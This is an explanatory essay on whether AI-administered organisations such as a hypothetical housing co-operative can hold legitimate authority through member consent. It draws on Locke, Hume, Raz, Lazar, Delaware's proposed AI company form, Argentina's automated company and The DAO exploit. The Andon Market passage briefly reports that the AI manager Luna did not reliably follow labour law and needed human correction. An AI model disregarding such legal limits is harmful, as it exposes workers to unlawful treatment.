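# The legitimacy of organisations run by AI: member consent and decisions reserved to humans

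## What an AI-run organisation is, and what it means for one to be legitimate

An AI-run organisation is a company, co-operative, association or other body in which an AI system, called its AI administrator, makes and carries out ordinary decisions without a human approving each one. People still set up, own and work for these organisations, and are affected by what they do.

Legitimacy is an organisation's moral right to make decisions that bind people. Philosophers have mostly asked about the legitimacy of states, but the question also arises for any body that expects people to follow its rules, such as a trade union, a university or a sports club. For voluntary bodies, the usual answer is that the members agreed, because they joined knowing the terms and have a vote. It is much less clear that this answer works when software makes the daily decisions.

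In a hypothetical housing co-operative of 400 households with one vote each, the members have handed daily business to an AI administrator. It sets the maintenance budget, allocates flats, orders repairs and enforces the house rules. These routine decisions matter to the residents. If the administrator gives a large flat to one family, another family cannot have it. If it puts off the lift repair until spring, someone on the sixth floor has to climb the stairs all winter.

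### Legitimacy, authority and consent

A member is a person who has joined the organisation and has a vote in it. In the co-operative, each household has one vote. An outsider is someone who has not joined but is affected by the organisation's decisions, such as a plumber waiting for payment or a family on the waiting list.

Authority is the power to give people duties by making decisions. Suppose the administrator rules on Monday that bicycles must be out of the stairwell by Friday. If it has authority, the ruling makes it wrong for a member to leave hers there over the weekend. An administrator that controls the door locks can shut her out, and one that writes good emails can persuade her to move the bicycle, but the ability to force or persuade her doesn't show that she has a duty to obey. This distinction matters for software, which may well control the locks and the bank account from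 the first day.

Consent is a voluntary and informed act by which a person accepts an obligation or gives another a right. A signature is only evidence of consent. Someone who signs up to a housing organisation because they would otherwise sleep in a car, or without ever learning that software will allocate its flats, may have signed without consenting.

The co-operative could be legal, popular or efficient and still lack the right to bind anyone. In everyday speech, "legitimate" often means little more than one of these.

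Legitimacy is different from legality. If a housing statute lets the founders of a co-operative keep all the votes for themselves, and they do, their decisions are lawful, but the voteless households can still fairly complain that nobody gave the founders a right to rule them. Ten neighbours who agree on a rota for a shared garden are bound by it even if they never register anything.

An organisation can be popular without being legitimate. Suppose a software firm starts running the estate unasked, does it so well that nine households in ten tell a survey they approve, and then sends everyone a bill. Nobody owes it anything, because approving of what someone does is different from agreeing to pay for it or to obey. Such surveys measure perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that an organisation has the right to decide, and people can be wrong about that.

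Efficiency cannot replace members' consent, though with AI it is perhaps the most tempting substitute. If the AI administrator of the estate next door gets lifts repaired in half the time, that is a good reason for members to hire it, but its instructions to them are only advice until they do.

### Three degrees of automation

How hard the question of legitimacy becomes depends on how much the people in charge leave to the software. There are roughly three arrangements:

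- Fixed code. A program carries out a rule that people wrote beforehand: rent leaves the account on the first of the month, and a late payment costs 2% extra. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, works partly in this way. Programs on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls) carry out some of its rules.
- An AI adviser to human managers. The system ranks the applicants for a flat, and a committee of members reads the ranking and chooses.
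- An AI agent with discretion. The members give the system a goal, a budget and the means to act, and leave it to work out the steps. The co-operative's administrator is of this kind.

With fixed code, a member can, at least in principle, read the rule before she agrees to it, so her consent can cover the decision itself. When an AI only advises, a person makes the decision, and members can ask that person for reasons or vote them out. An AI agent with discretion is there to handle cases that nobody foresaw, so nobody can list its decisions in advance, and no human makes them. Members can therefore consent only to having the agent decide, not to the decisions themselves.

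An obvious reply is that members of an ordinary co-operative do exactly that whenever they elect a manager. The reply is strong, and much of the case for AI-run organisations rests on it, but the comparison is imperfect. A human manager has duties of her own that courts can enforce, and she is recognisably the same person from one annual meeting to the next. An AI agent has no property to lose, and its supplier can replace the underlying model overnight.

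### A shop with an AI manager

An AI agent called Luna has managed Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, since the spring of 2026. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

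It is uncertain how much of this Luna decides. According to *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post in Luna's voice, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and takes questions to "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes the arrangement as having no human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026). Both accounts come from the people running the experiment or from the system itself, and the best-documented decision so far does not fit them well.

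With that decision, Luna, which runs on a version of Anthropic's model Claude, fired an employee, as Perrigo (2026) reported in August in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* gives the sequence from the shop's logs. Luna had written a staff handbook, which then dropped out of its working memory, and it consulted the handbook only after Andon Labs prompted it. Luna first recommended a formal warning. A staff member at the lab then told it about earlier conversations with the worker and asked it to consider whether this was "really the right fit", which Petersson later conceded was "a leading question". Luna then recommended dismissal. Stan adds that humans at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

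So the headline case of an AI boss firing a human looks more like an AI advising a manager who already had an answer in mind. Other parts of the business also depend on people. Andon Labs formally employs all the workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), the lab has had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. The experiment is still genuine, since Luna does seem to handle ordering, pricing and rotas largely alone. But the case shows that an organisation's description of itself is weak evidence of who makes which decisions.

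The shop is not efficient either. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store* reports that its balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months. etailment puts revenue over that period at about $20,000, roughly what the lab paid Anthropic to use the model. A later model may well turn a profit, but that would not settle whether it has the right to give orders. Mint's report quotes a more relevant remark from Felix Carson, who works in the shop: "It's nauseating, but I'm here because I need work." Nobody forced Carson to take the job, but how far need makes an agreement less than voluntary is an old problem about consent. The same problem will arise for anyone who joins a housing co-operative because they need somewhere to live.

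### Three legal forms

Andon Market is an experiment inside an ordinary company. Lawmakers in three places have gone further by adding automated management to company law, or trying to.

Wyoming was the first to legislate. Its 2021 statute, amended in 2022 and still in force, lets a DAO register as a limited liability company (one whose owners risk only what they put in) and declare itself "algorithmically managed", provided that someone can update the code. The drafters had blockchain programs in mind, so the law is close to the fixed-code end of the range.

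Delaware has proposed a legal entity for AI agents that have discretion. The state created an AI Commission in 2024. The following year, the governor signed a resolution to begin work on a "sandbox", a scheme in which firms try out new technology under relaxed rules and official supervision (DeRobertis, *Gov. Meyer signs resolution to test AI in key industries*). The sandbox's fields included corporate governance. The result became widely known in July 2026, when *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) presented the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. This is the proponents' account, since John Nay runs Norm Ai, a firm that sells AI for legal work, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

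In their description, an AI agent manages the company's daily affairs. The company can hold property, take on debts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Its single member, a person or another entity, must keep it adequately funded but is not otherwise liable for its debts, except when the member uses the company for fraud or a wilful breach of law. The AIC must keep a log of its activities and tell anyone dealing with it that it is a test entity. A committee of officials, lawyers and technologists controls admission, and officials can suspend a company or ask a court to dissolve it. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) adds that an AIC would need no board of directors, executives or employees.

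Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that autonomous commerce is coming anyway, and that a legal identity gives courts a specific entity to hold responsible and order to pay damages. Critics doubt that the plan is needed and that its safeguards are adequate. The law professor David Hoffman, quoted in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, says the idea "seems like a solution in search of a problem". Frank Burns, a state representative, expects the liability shield to encourage the use of riskier models, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). In late October James Comer, the chair of the US House oversight committee, demanded the state's documents on the plan. Another problem, according to Quinn (2026) in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, is that the draft would exempt many of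 the records that companies file with the regulator from the state's freedom of information law. Quinn notes that nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature by mid-November, and at the end of that month Fasken described it as waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027.

Argentina's version was at first the boldest. In mid-2026 President Javier Milei's government sent the Senate a general reform of company law, which elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria* calls the deepest since 1972. It includes the *Sociedad Automatizada*, or automated company, which does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents "without requiring employees or human resources for its ordinary operation". The company's own assets cover any damage. An official close to the project cited Wyoming as a precedent, but the comparison is only partly apt because an AI agent has much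 more discretion than a blockchain program. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, researchers at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that the original text would even have allowed boards of directors made up of AI agents.

Lawyers quickly objected to the automated company. Infobae's legal commentary *Sociedades automatizadas y responsabilidad penal* (2026) describes a hypothetical automated company whose software bribes a foreign official. Argentine law on corporate crime presupposes that a human offered or promised the bribe, but in this case no human did. Minuto Uno's *No hay imputación sin personas* reports that a judge and a prosecutor made a similar point at the Senate's hearings. The country's main industrial association asked senators to drop both the automated company and the bill's provisions for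 DAOs.

In August the government gave way, at least in part. According to La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado*, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that such companies would need a responsible person, who could be a natural *or legal* person. She also suggested that the governing body include at least one legal person competent to control automated systems. She spoke of "human" control, and much of the coverage took it that way, but a legal person can be another company. Read literally, the new rule might not put a human in charge, although the senators had still to settle the wording. iProfesional later described the bill as still under discussion in Congress and open to change, and there were no reports of a vote by early October.

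### From liability to membership

Most of the argument in Delaware and Argentina is about liability, meaning who pays or goes to prison when an automated company does harm. Liability is important, but it is a separate question from legitimacy, because a company could compensate everyone it injures and still have had no right to tell them what to do.

Member consent also plays a very small part in these legal forms. An AIC has one member, whose agreement is easy to get, and nearly everyone else it deals with is an outsider. Andon Market's staff have no vote on how the shop is run. A DAO can have thousands of voting token-holders, but many of them can easily leave by selling their tokens. Consent is a harder problem in the co-operative, because its 400 households disagree with one another, live under the administrator's decisions every day, and would have to move house to leave.

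Suppose, then, that the members have voted to appoint the administrator, after a proper debate and by a large majority. Three questions follow:

1. What can their consent grant? Perhaps it gives the administrator's decisions real authority over the members, including those who voted against, or perhaps it only permits the administrator to act until someone objects.
2. What must the members keep back? Ordering a new boiler seems safe to hand over. Evicting a household, or changing the rules on how members vote, seems rather different.
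3. Does keeping it back work? In San Francisco humans kept the final say over a dismissal and steered the agent towards the answer they wanted. In the co-operative the influence could easily run the other way, with a committee that holds the final say over evictions and signs whatever the administrator sends it.

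## Can members' consent give the organisation authority over them?

Suppose a member voted against appointing the administrator and lost, and the administrator has now ordered her to clear her bicycle from the stairwell by Friday. The usual explanation of why she must comply is that by joining the co-operative she agreed to go along with some decisions she would not have made herself. John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) gives the classic version of this explanation. Locke was writing about states, but his argument probably fits a housing co-operative better than it fitted England.

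### Locke's argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. People are by nature free and equal, so nobody is born with a right to command anyone else.
2. A person therefore comes under someone's authority only by her own consent.
3. Someone who joins an association knowing its terms gives that consent.
4. An association has to act as one body, and its members will never all agree. Whoever joins therefore also agrees to accept what the majority decides, unless the members have settled on some larger number.
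5. Members hand over only the power that the purposes of the association need.

A majority can therefore put a duty on a member who voted against it, as long as the decision serves the purposes people joined for.

Locke's argument for majority rule matters a lot in a body of 400 households. He thought unanimity "next to impossible", because illness and business keep people away from meetings and those who do come disagree. He added that someone who promises to obey only the decisions she likes is as free as she was before, and so has promised nothing. This is a good reason to have some rule for settling disagreements, but a weaker reason to choose majority rule, since drawing lots would also settle them. For majority rule in particular, Locke relies on a comparison with physics, in which a body moves where the greater force carries it. His starting point that no member ranks above another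 gives a better reason, because it implies that each vote should count the same. Locke also allowed people who have formed a community to set up whatever form of government they think fit, so this part of his argument doesn't rule out an AI administrator.

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), a standard modern work on the subject, the philosopher A. John Simmons accepts that authority needs consent and applies that requirement more strictly than Locke did. Locke needed nearly everyone to have consented, but most people had never said that they did, so he allowed for tacit consent. On Locke's view, as Justice Harvard's *Lecture 8* summarises it, people who choose to live in a society thereby agree to pay the taxes that its majority sets.

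Simmons thinks that silence can amount to consent only if, roughly, the person knows that someone is asking for her agreement, has a definite period in which to object, can object easily, and won't face ruin if she does. Merely living in a country doesn't meet these conditions. He concludes that most people have never consented to their state, and that existing states mostly lack legitimacy even where there is a good case for having them.

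The co-operative could easily meet Simmons's conditions. Suppose it writes to every household in April, saying that the administrator will start reading the heating meters in June and that any household may refuse, without penalty, by ticking a box before 15 May. A household's silence would then be a sign of consent. It would be a very weak sign if the notice had appeared only on page nine of the newsletter, where many households could miss it.

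### Hume's objection

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), Hume agreed with Locke that people must first have come under authority by their own consent, because they are so nearly equal in strength and intelligence that nothing else could have brought them under it. But he objected to treating everyone born since as having consented. Most people believe that they owe allegiance by birth, he argued, and it is absurd to infer a choice from someone who does not think she has one.

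Many people also could not leave if they wanted to. Hume asked whether "a poor peasant or artizan has a free choice to leave his country" if he speaks only his own language and lives from day to day on a small wage. He thought one might as well claim that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea.

The point about birth is a weak objection to consent in voluntary associations. A person joins the co-operative on a particular day, by signing something, and knows that she could have declined. The co-operative's powers are also much smaller than a state's. Locke defined political power as a right to make laws with penalties up to death, whereas the co-operative can fine a member or, at worst, end her membership and ask a court to evict her.

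How well they answer the point about the peasant depends on the association. A member who dislikes her chess club can stop going, but leaving a housing co-operative means finding another flat, paying a deposit and perhaps moving a child to a new school. Software can make leaving harder. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites an argument by Engels that people who cannot take their data with them become locked in to a service, and lose bargaining power when its prices or terms change. The co-operative's administrator may hold ten years of a member's rent and repair records and her place in the queue for a larger flat. If she would lose these by leaving, she has another reason to put up with decisions she objects to.

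### When joining counts as consent

Joining is valid consent only if a person knows what she is agreeing to and has a reasonable alternative. For the agreement to keep binding her as things change, it must also have a defined scope, and she must be able to leave without severe hardship. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) apply the consent test to automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or helps make decisions about people, such as programs that screen job applicants or score defendants before trial. They find that these systems often leave people both uninformed and without a choice.

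Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish two kinds of opacity that limit the information people have. Operational opacity arises when a firm keeps its system secret, or when people cannot tell that someone is using it on them. Technical opacity arises when even experts cannot fully trace how a model gets from its inputs to its outputs. Firms could reduce operational opacity by disclosing more, including what data they trained the model on and what outcomes people can expect. They are more pessimistic about technical opacity, because methods for explaining a model may give only a simplified picture, and part of the public will probably never understand enough to give meaningful consent.

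This standard looks too demanding for a co-operative. Members do not understand how a human manager's mind works either, and patients validly consent to operations they do not understand. A member needs to know which matters the administrator decides, what it takes into account, how often it has gone wrong, who supplies it and how to challenge it. The error rate is the hardest of these to establish. A patient can rely on the results of thousands of earlier operations, but a new AI administrator may have no record, and an old record may no longer apply once the supplier changes the model. People who join early should be told that they are agreeing to something closer to an experiment.

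Stone and Mittelstadt worry more about the lack of alternatives. A service may have only one provider, every provider may use automated systems, or the providers that don't may be too far away to use. If every landlord in a city uses the same letting software, a family cannot avoid it by choosing another landlord, and cannot reasonably be expected to go without housing. They conclude that consent can at best legitimate low-stakes systems, where people can reasonably be expected to do without the service.

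However, consent probably doesn't always require a reasonable alternative. A patient who will die without an operation has none, and her consent is still valid. Someone exploiting a lack of options seems to undermine consent more than the lack itself does. A co-operative doesn't wrong a family with nowhere else to go by offering them a fair rent, but it does wrong them if it adds a clause that lets the administrator read their private messages, knowing that they cannot refuse. So a person's need is a reason to examine the terms closely, but it doesn't invalidate every agreement they make.

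A member's original agreement can bind her even if leaving is expensive. Someone who knowingly takes out a 25-year mortgage owes the money, however much it costs to get out. The cost of leaving matters more when the co-operative treats staying as agreement to a new rule. Her staying is some evidence that she accepts the rule if she could leave cheaply, but not if leaving would cost her a year's income. This problem arises more often under AI administration, because the software can change several times a year.

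A member can consent to kinds of decision, such as repairs, budgets, allocations and house rules. Locke noticed that early communities often gave one man power without express limits because they trusted his honesty and prudence, and that people sought limits only later, once their rulers had developed interests of their own. But he insisted that even the early rulers held power only for the public good. By the same reasoning, an instruction to "manage the estate well" covers ordering a boiler but not telling the police which members attend political meetings. Many cases fall between these two, and the administrator has to settle them when the instruction is that vague, so it partly decides the extent of its own powers.

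### A founder, a buyer and a tenant

The founder helped write the rules, attended the meetings about the administrator and voted. Her consent is about as strong as consent can be, and even Hume would have accepted it. Even if she voted against the administrator, the appointment binds her, because she had agreed to accept majority decisions about how to run the estate. Her best objection would be that the majority had no right to make this decision, for instance because the founding rules promised management by elected members.

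The later buyer acquired her flat, and the membership that goes with it, three years afterwards, so she never voted on the administrator. According to the course notes in the University of Oregon's *Two Treatises of Government*, Locke held that one generation may not bind the next. He also held that whoever buys land inside a commonwealth takes it subject to its government. These two claims are easier to reconcile in a co-operative than in a state, because the buyer signs for herself.

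The quality of her consent therefore depends mostly on what the seller and the co-operative told her. If the administrator's powers appeared on page 60 of a pack that arrived the day before she completed the purchase, her consent is not much better than that of someone who clicks "accept" on a website. A single page explaining these powers in plain language, sent before she makes an offer, would fix most of this problem.

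The tenant rents his flat from the co-operative. He is a member with a vote, but he cannot afford anywhere else within reach of his job, so, much like Hume's peasant, he has little real choice about leaving. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that poorer people have fewer alternatives, so a consent standard implies that automated systems are illegitimate most often for them. In the co-operative, the order to clear the stairwell would, oddly, bind the founder on the second floor but not the tenant on the third.

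If the terms were fair when he signed, the better view is that his signature still obliges him to pay the rent and move his bicycle. But the co-operative cannot treat his staying as approval of anything it has done since, so it needs another reason why new rules bind him.

### What members cannot grant

The neighbour has never joined the co-operative. The administrator schedules roof repairs for six in the morning, which wakes her, and has installed a camera that overlooks her garden. Even a unanimous vote of the 400 households would not give the co-operative authority over her. Locke allowed any number of people to form a community because doing so "injures not the freedom of the rest", so his argument gives no reason to allow it where it does injure their freedom. The co-operative can tell the neighbour to keep off its land, but that right comes from owning the land and doesn't depend on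 its members' votes.

Other outsiders have different complaints. The plumber has an enforceable contract. A lodger in a member's flat has signed nothing with the co-operative, though he chose to live in a building with house rules. The family on the waiting list perhaps has the most at stake and the least say, since the administrator's allocations determine whether they get a home. The co-operative owes all of them fair treatment, and its members' agreement to a policy is no defence against a charge of unfairness.

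Members' consent is also limited because nobody can hand over a right she does not have. A member can allow the administrator to enter her flat to fix a leak or to take a fine out of her deposit, but she cannot allow it to enter the neighbour's garden. If 400 people each lack that right, they do not gain it by voting together. They also cannot authorise the administrator to fine a passing teenager who sprays paint on the wall.

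The co-operative can allocate flats because it owns them, and it got them from people who had the right to sell or contribute them. Its power therefore derives from individuals' rights, even though no single member could allocate the flats before the co-operative existed. There are also some rights that people cannot sign away. Most philosophers think that people cannot sell themselves into slavery, and a clause that forbade members ever to leave would fail for a similar reason.

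### Whether members are like platform users

Technology companies often defend their power by pointing out that users accepted the terms and are free to leave. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) gives the most developed reply in *Lecture I*. He writes about social networks, marketplaces, search engines and chatbots, which he calls algorithmic intermediaries because they stand between people and shape what they can do with one another. He calls the right to govern "authority" and uses "legitimacy" only for proper procedure, but like this report, he asks who may decide for others.

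Lazar first argues that one person's consent does little when its effects fall on other people. If enough others join a platform, someone who refuses still suffers the consequences. If she then joins, she shows only that she would rather have the small benefits as well. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he gives the example of a user whose personal data allows a company to infer things about people who shared none. He says users have no authority to impose the burdens of their own consent on others.

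Lazar also argues that staying on a platform gives it authority over a user only if the user has a reasonable alternative. If the only choice is between two awful platforms, neither gains authority. More competition would not solve this, since a badly run platform could claim authority over its users simply because a well-run rival existed. As MacInnes reports in *Algorithms and the justification of power*, Lazar likens this to making the good company subsidise the bad one's behaviour.

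Lazar's last reply would apply even if everyone were well informed and could leave without losing anything. A take-it-or-leave-it offer still puts one party above the others and gives the others no part in shaping the rules they share. In *Lecture II* (2024), Lazar imagines an AI that governs all public communication fairly and protects everyone's rights, and asks what gives it the right to rule. Lazar answers that users' consent is relevant but too fragile to settle the matter.

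Only some of these replies apply to the co-operative. Lazar's point about burdens on others applies in full to the neighbour, and his point about alternatives applies to the tenant. But his point about equality is much weaker against a body whose members have one vote each, can change the rules and can dismiss the administrator. Lazar wants the people subject to a power to authorise it democratically, and the co-operative's members more or less do.

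The point would apply again if voting became a formality. Lazar worries in *Lecture II* about "participation theatre", and mentions Meta's Oversight Board, which has made some good rulings about content on Meta's platforms but has its remit set by the company. A members' meeting could also become participation theatre if the administrator wrote the agenda.

Lazar also observes that software can often govern people without giving orders, which is a problem for any theory that ties authority to obedience. If the stairwell door will not open for anyone wheeling a bicycle, members have no order to obey or disobey, but someone has still decided where bicycles may go. He concludes that the right to govern corresponds to a duty not to resist, rather than a duty to obey. He also thinks that people endorse a government more clearly by not resisting it, when they could resist with little effort or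 risk, than by not leaving. If he is right, a co-operative that wants to know whether its members accept a rule should generally make it a rule they can break.

Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, replies that law has always worked this way too. Women in the United States were not eligible for credit in their own names until 1974. She prefers to start from the options people need to avoid oppression rather than from who has the right to govern. Her approach is useful for the tenant and the neighbour because it lets us ask, without first settling who consented to what, whether they can get a repair done or a complaint heard.

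### Authority without consent

If consent does not fully account for the tenant's duties, the service conception of authority might. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a body has authority over someone on a given matter if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by relying on her own judgement. Members of the co-operative already have reason to avoid dying in a fire. If the administrator has the inspection reports and knows which doors hold back smoke, a member who follows its instructions will do better than one who guesses. She should also let the instruction replace her own calculation, since the administrator has already weighed the same considerations.

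This account suits an AI administrator well because it doesn't require members to sign anything, have a realistic way to leave or understand the model. It applies to tenants as readily as to founders. It also has sensible limits. The administrator might have authority about fire doors over most members but not over a retired fire engineer, and it would have no authority where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well, such as in choosing whom to marry.

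Stone and Mittelstadt object that being good at making a decision does not entitle anyone to make it. Even if you could invest a friend's money much better than she does, you would have no right to manage it. Raz has a reasonable answer, which is that people should decide some things for themselves, including what to do with their own money. The laundry rota is different because somebody has to settle it for everyone.

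Raz's service conception has trouble explaining who should have authority. Suppose two systems would run the estate equally well. The members choose one, but the supplier of the other takes over the locks and the bank account, and people do fine by following it. On Raz's account the second system seems to have authority, although the members chose the first. Members also have to judge whether an administrator improves on their own decisions, and they can hardly leave that judgement to the administrator. Someone still has to appoint the system, though Raz's test is a good one for deciding which to appoint and when to remove it.

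Public reason is another candidate. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject, and when its defenders can justify those essentials by reasons that people of different faiths and philosophies share. Reuben Binns proposes extending the idea to algorithmic decisions. The main appeal of public reason is that it protects people who keep losing votes. A majority may outvote the tenant on the budget, but it may not put him at the bottom of the repairs list because of his religion.

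Stone and Mittelstadt reply that shared reasons cannot settle many of the questions automated systems raise, because Rawls meant them for fundamental questions and these are detailed ones. Their example is predicting which offenders will reoffend, where reasonable people disagree about how many errors of one kind to accept to avoid errors of the other. The co-operative would face the same problem with a system for detecting illegal subletting, since catching more cheats means accusing more innocent households.

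They do make an exception for fairly homogeneous groups, and a co-operative whose members joined for a stated purpose might qualify. But a shared commitment to affordable, well-kept homes will not settle whether the ground-floor flat should go to a family of five or a disabled couple. Public reason helps more with ruling out bad grounds for a decision than with choosing between decent ones.

Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation. On this view, the trouble with power is that it lets some people decide for others, not that it restricts freedom, which is unavoidable when people with conflicting interests live together. If everyone has equal influence over who decides and within what limits, nobody stands above anyone else. This helps the tenant, because his vote counts as much as the founder's even if he can't afford to leave.

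Voters also do not need technical knowledge. A legislature authorises insurance companies and sets their capital requirements without fixing anyone's premium, and members could likewise authorise an administrator and limit its powers without approving each repair. Members will never have perfectly equal influence, since a retired solicitor has more time for meetings than a nurse who works nights, but Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, so this inequality need not rule it out.

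However, equal votes do not protect members from the other voters. MacInnes remarks that "normal people", as well as governments and big business, may endanger individual freedom online. For example, 390 households could vote to have the administrator monitor the noise made by the other ten.

Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that theories designed for states fit automated systems badly, partly because automation creates new relations of power even where the old ones were legitimate. When American courts began using COMPAS, a program that scores defendants before trial, its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over detention that had belonged to the state. A co-operative that hires an AI administrator similarly gives the supplier some influence over who lives where. Members' consent to management by an elected committee does not cover this, so the motion to appoint the administrator should at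 least name the supplier and state what it may and may not do.

Their pessimism about consent is less persuasive for membership bodies. Most of their examples involve defendants, patients or job applicants, who did not choose the system and cannot remove it. Members of a co-operative can choose and remove it, at least collectively, so consent can be combined with democratic authorisation. Consent explains why the co-operative's rules bind the buyer and not the neighbour. If consent were not required, the 400 households could outvote the neighbour about her own garden. The vote helps to explain why the rules still bind the tenant after they have changed in ways he never agreed to and cannot afford to escape. Without the vote, his original signature would be the only evidence of his consent.

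## What members have agreed to when the software changes

A vote can explain why a new rule binds a member who never agreed to it. But an AI administrator can start acting differently when no rule has changed and nobody has voted, because its supplier has replaced the model or because it has met a case that nobody thought of. Whether its decisions still bind a member then depends on what she agreed to in the first place. She could have agreed to any of these:

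- The code as it runs. She accepts whatever the program does, including results that surprise its authors.
- The purpose the code serves. She accepts the program as a means to affordable, well-kept homes, and a result that defeats this purpose falls outside her consent.
- A particular system under stated limits. She accepts this model, from this supplier, for these kinds of decision.

Suppose the administrator treats a flat as empty when nobody has used the door key for 90 days. A member spends four months in hospital, and the administrator offers her flat to the next family on the list. If she agreed to the code as it runs, she has lost her home. If she agreed to its purpose, she probably hasn't, since the 90-day test is meant to stop flats standing unused. But someone has to decide what the purpose is, and a family that has waited three years may see it differently. If she agreed to a system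 under limits, the answer depends on whether the written limits bar the administrator from ending a tenancy. Written limits are more predictable than a purpose, but they don't protect members from unexpected decisions that the limits allow.

### The DAO

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether. Members bought tokens with ether and voted on which projects to fund. According to *Revisiting "The DAO"*, an analysis by the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, the fund raised ether worth about $150 million in spring 2016, around 14% of all ether in existence, and 22,873 accounts held its tokens.

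The fund ran on smart contracts, programs that carry out transactions automatically. *Decentralised autonomous organisations summary of scoping paper* (2026) explains that some supporters of DAOs believe "code is law" and think outside laws are unnecessary because the technology ensures that things run as intended. The DAO's terms followed this idea. *Avoiding smart contract conflicts despite ambiguity*, an article by the law firm Porter Wright, reports that members agreed to disregard the website's explanations wherever they differed from the code, because "The DAO's code controls and sets forth all terms of The DAO Creation".

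Hinkes (2021) argues that smart contracts are instructions to computers and not legal agreements. The DAO fits this view well, because its code had priority only because people had accepted a document written in English that gave it priority.

The code included a "split" function, which let members who disagreed with the majority move their ether into a new fund, called a child DAO. On 17 June someone used this exit right to drain ether from the main fund. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, explained the method the same day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016). The attacker called the split function and then called it again from inside the first call, before the code had recorded the withdrawal, and so collected ether many times in one transaction. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, which Morris (2016) valued at more than $60 million, or about a third of the fund.

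An open letter signed "The Attacker" appeared the next day. *Ethereum* (2016), a post to the nettime mailing list, reproduces it in full. The writer claimed to have used an "explicitly coded feature", quoted The DAO's terms in support, and said that taking the ether back would amount to seizing lawful property. The letter may be fake, and CryptoCoinsNews reported Buterin as saying that its signature "looks shady". But its argument is hard to fault on the wording of the terms, whoever wrote it.

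The code is weak evidence of what The DAO's members consented to. BitMEX's analysis found that the code did not always do what its developers had described or intended, and that they did not seem to fully understand their programming language. If the developers didn't know what the split function allowed, the members can hardly have agreed to it knowingly. Members may have accepted the risk of bugs, but accepting a risk of loss does not give anyone the right to cause it, just as leaving a bicycle unlocked does not give anyone the right to steal it.

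A few days later, a group of developers and security experts called the Robin Hood Group exploited the same flaw to move about 8.1 million ether out of the attacker's reach. This is another problem for the view that the code settled the matter, because the rescuers used the code in the same way as the attacker. Anyone who says that only the attacker did wrong has to appeal to what the fund was for.

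### The vote and the fork

The attacker could not spend the ether straight away, because the owner of a child DAO could not withdraw anything until a voting period had ended. Ethereum's developers first proposed to block the attacker's transactions, but dropped the plan on 28 June after finding a serious flaw in it. The remaining option was a "hard fork", a change to Ethereum's own software that would reassign the ether.

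The Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit body behind the platform, said that it was not its place to decide whether to fork. On 15 July, Wilcke (2016) announced in *To fork or not to fork* that an online poll called carbonvote would determine the default setting in Geth, one of the main programs for running Ethereum. The poll gave one vote to each unit of ether, so large holders had more influence. Bitcoin Magazine reported that voting closed in less than 24 hours and was publicised only in a blog post and on Twitter and Reddit. The poll favoured the fork, but the magazine also reported doubts about whether enough people had taken part.

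On 20 July the fork moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract, from which members could reclaim one ether for every 100 tokens. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners (the people whose computers process the transactions) took part. The rest could keep running the old software, and some did. Their blockchain became Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the money, worth about $60 million by late 2017.

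Supporters of the fork thought The DAO's members had joined an investment fund and had not agreed to give a third of it to a stranger. They also thought Ethereum's users had accepted a network that its participants could change. Buterin called the fork a democratic decision rather than an edict from the Foundation, according to IBTimes UK's *Soft fork vulnerability means a mining oligopoly cannot engage in censorship*. One miner defended the fork in *An open letter to the attacker*, arguing that Ethereum's code leaves each miner free to choose which transactions to process, so anyone who, like the attacker, treats code as the final authority has to accept that miners may ignore the attacker's transactions.

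The opponents thought Ethereum's users had instead accepted the platform's promise that applications would "run exactly as programmed". Ethereum Classic's declaration of independence cited that promise and resolved that nobody could reverse a transaction for any reason. It also called the carbonvote poll unrepresentative and complained that the organisers had described it as unofficial until the day before they relied on it.

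The two sides were partly talking about different organisations. The opponents were arguing about Ethereum, and many of its users had never joined The DAO. The voters were holders of ether, whether or not they had a stake in The DAO, and according to Bitcoin Magazine several people at the Ethereum Foundation owned DAO tokens. Ethereum, the larger organisation, overrode The DAO's code by a method that the members of neither organisation had agreed to beforehand.

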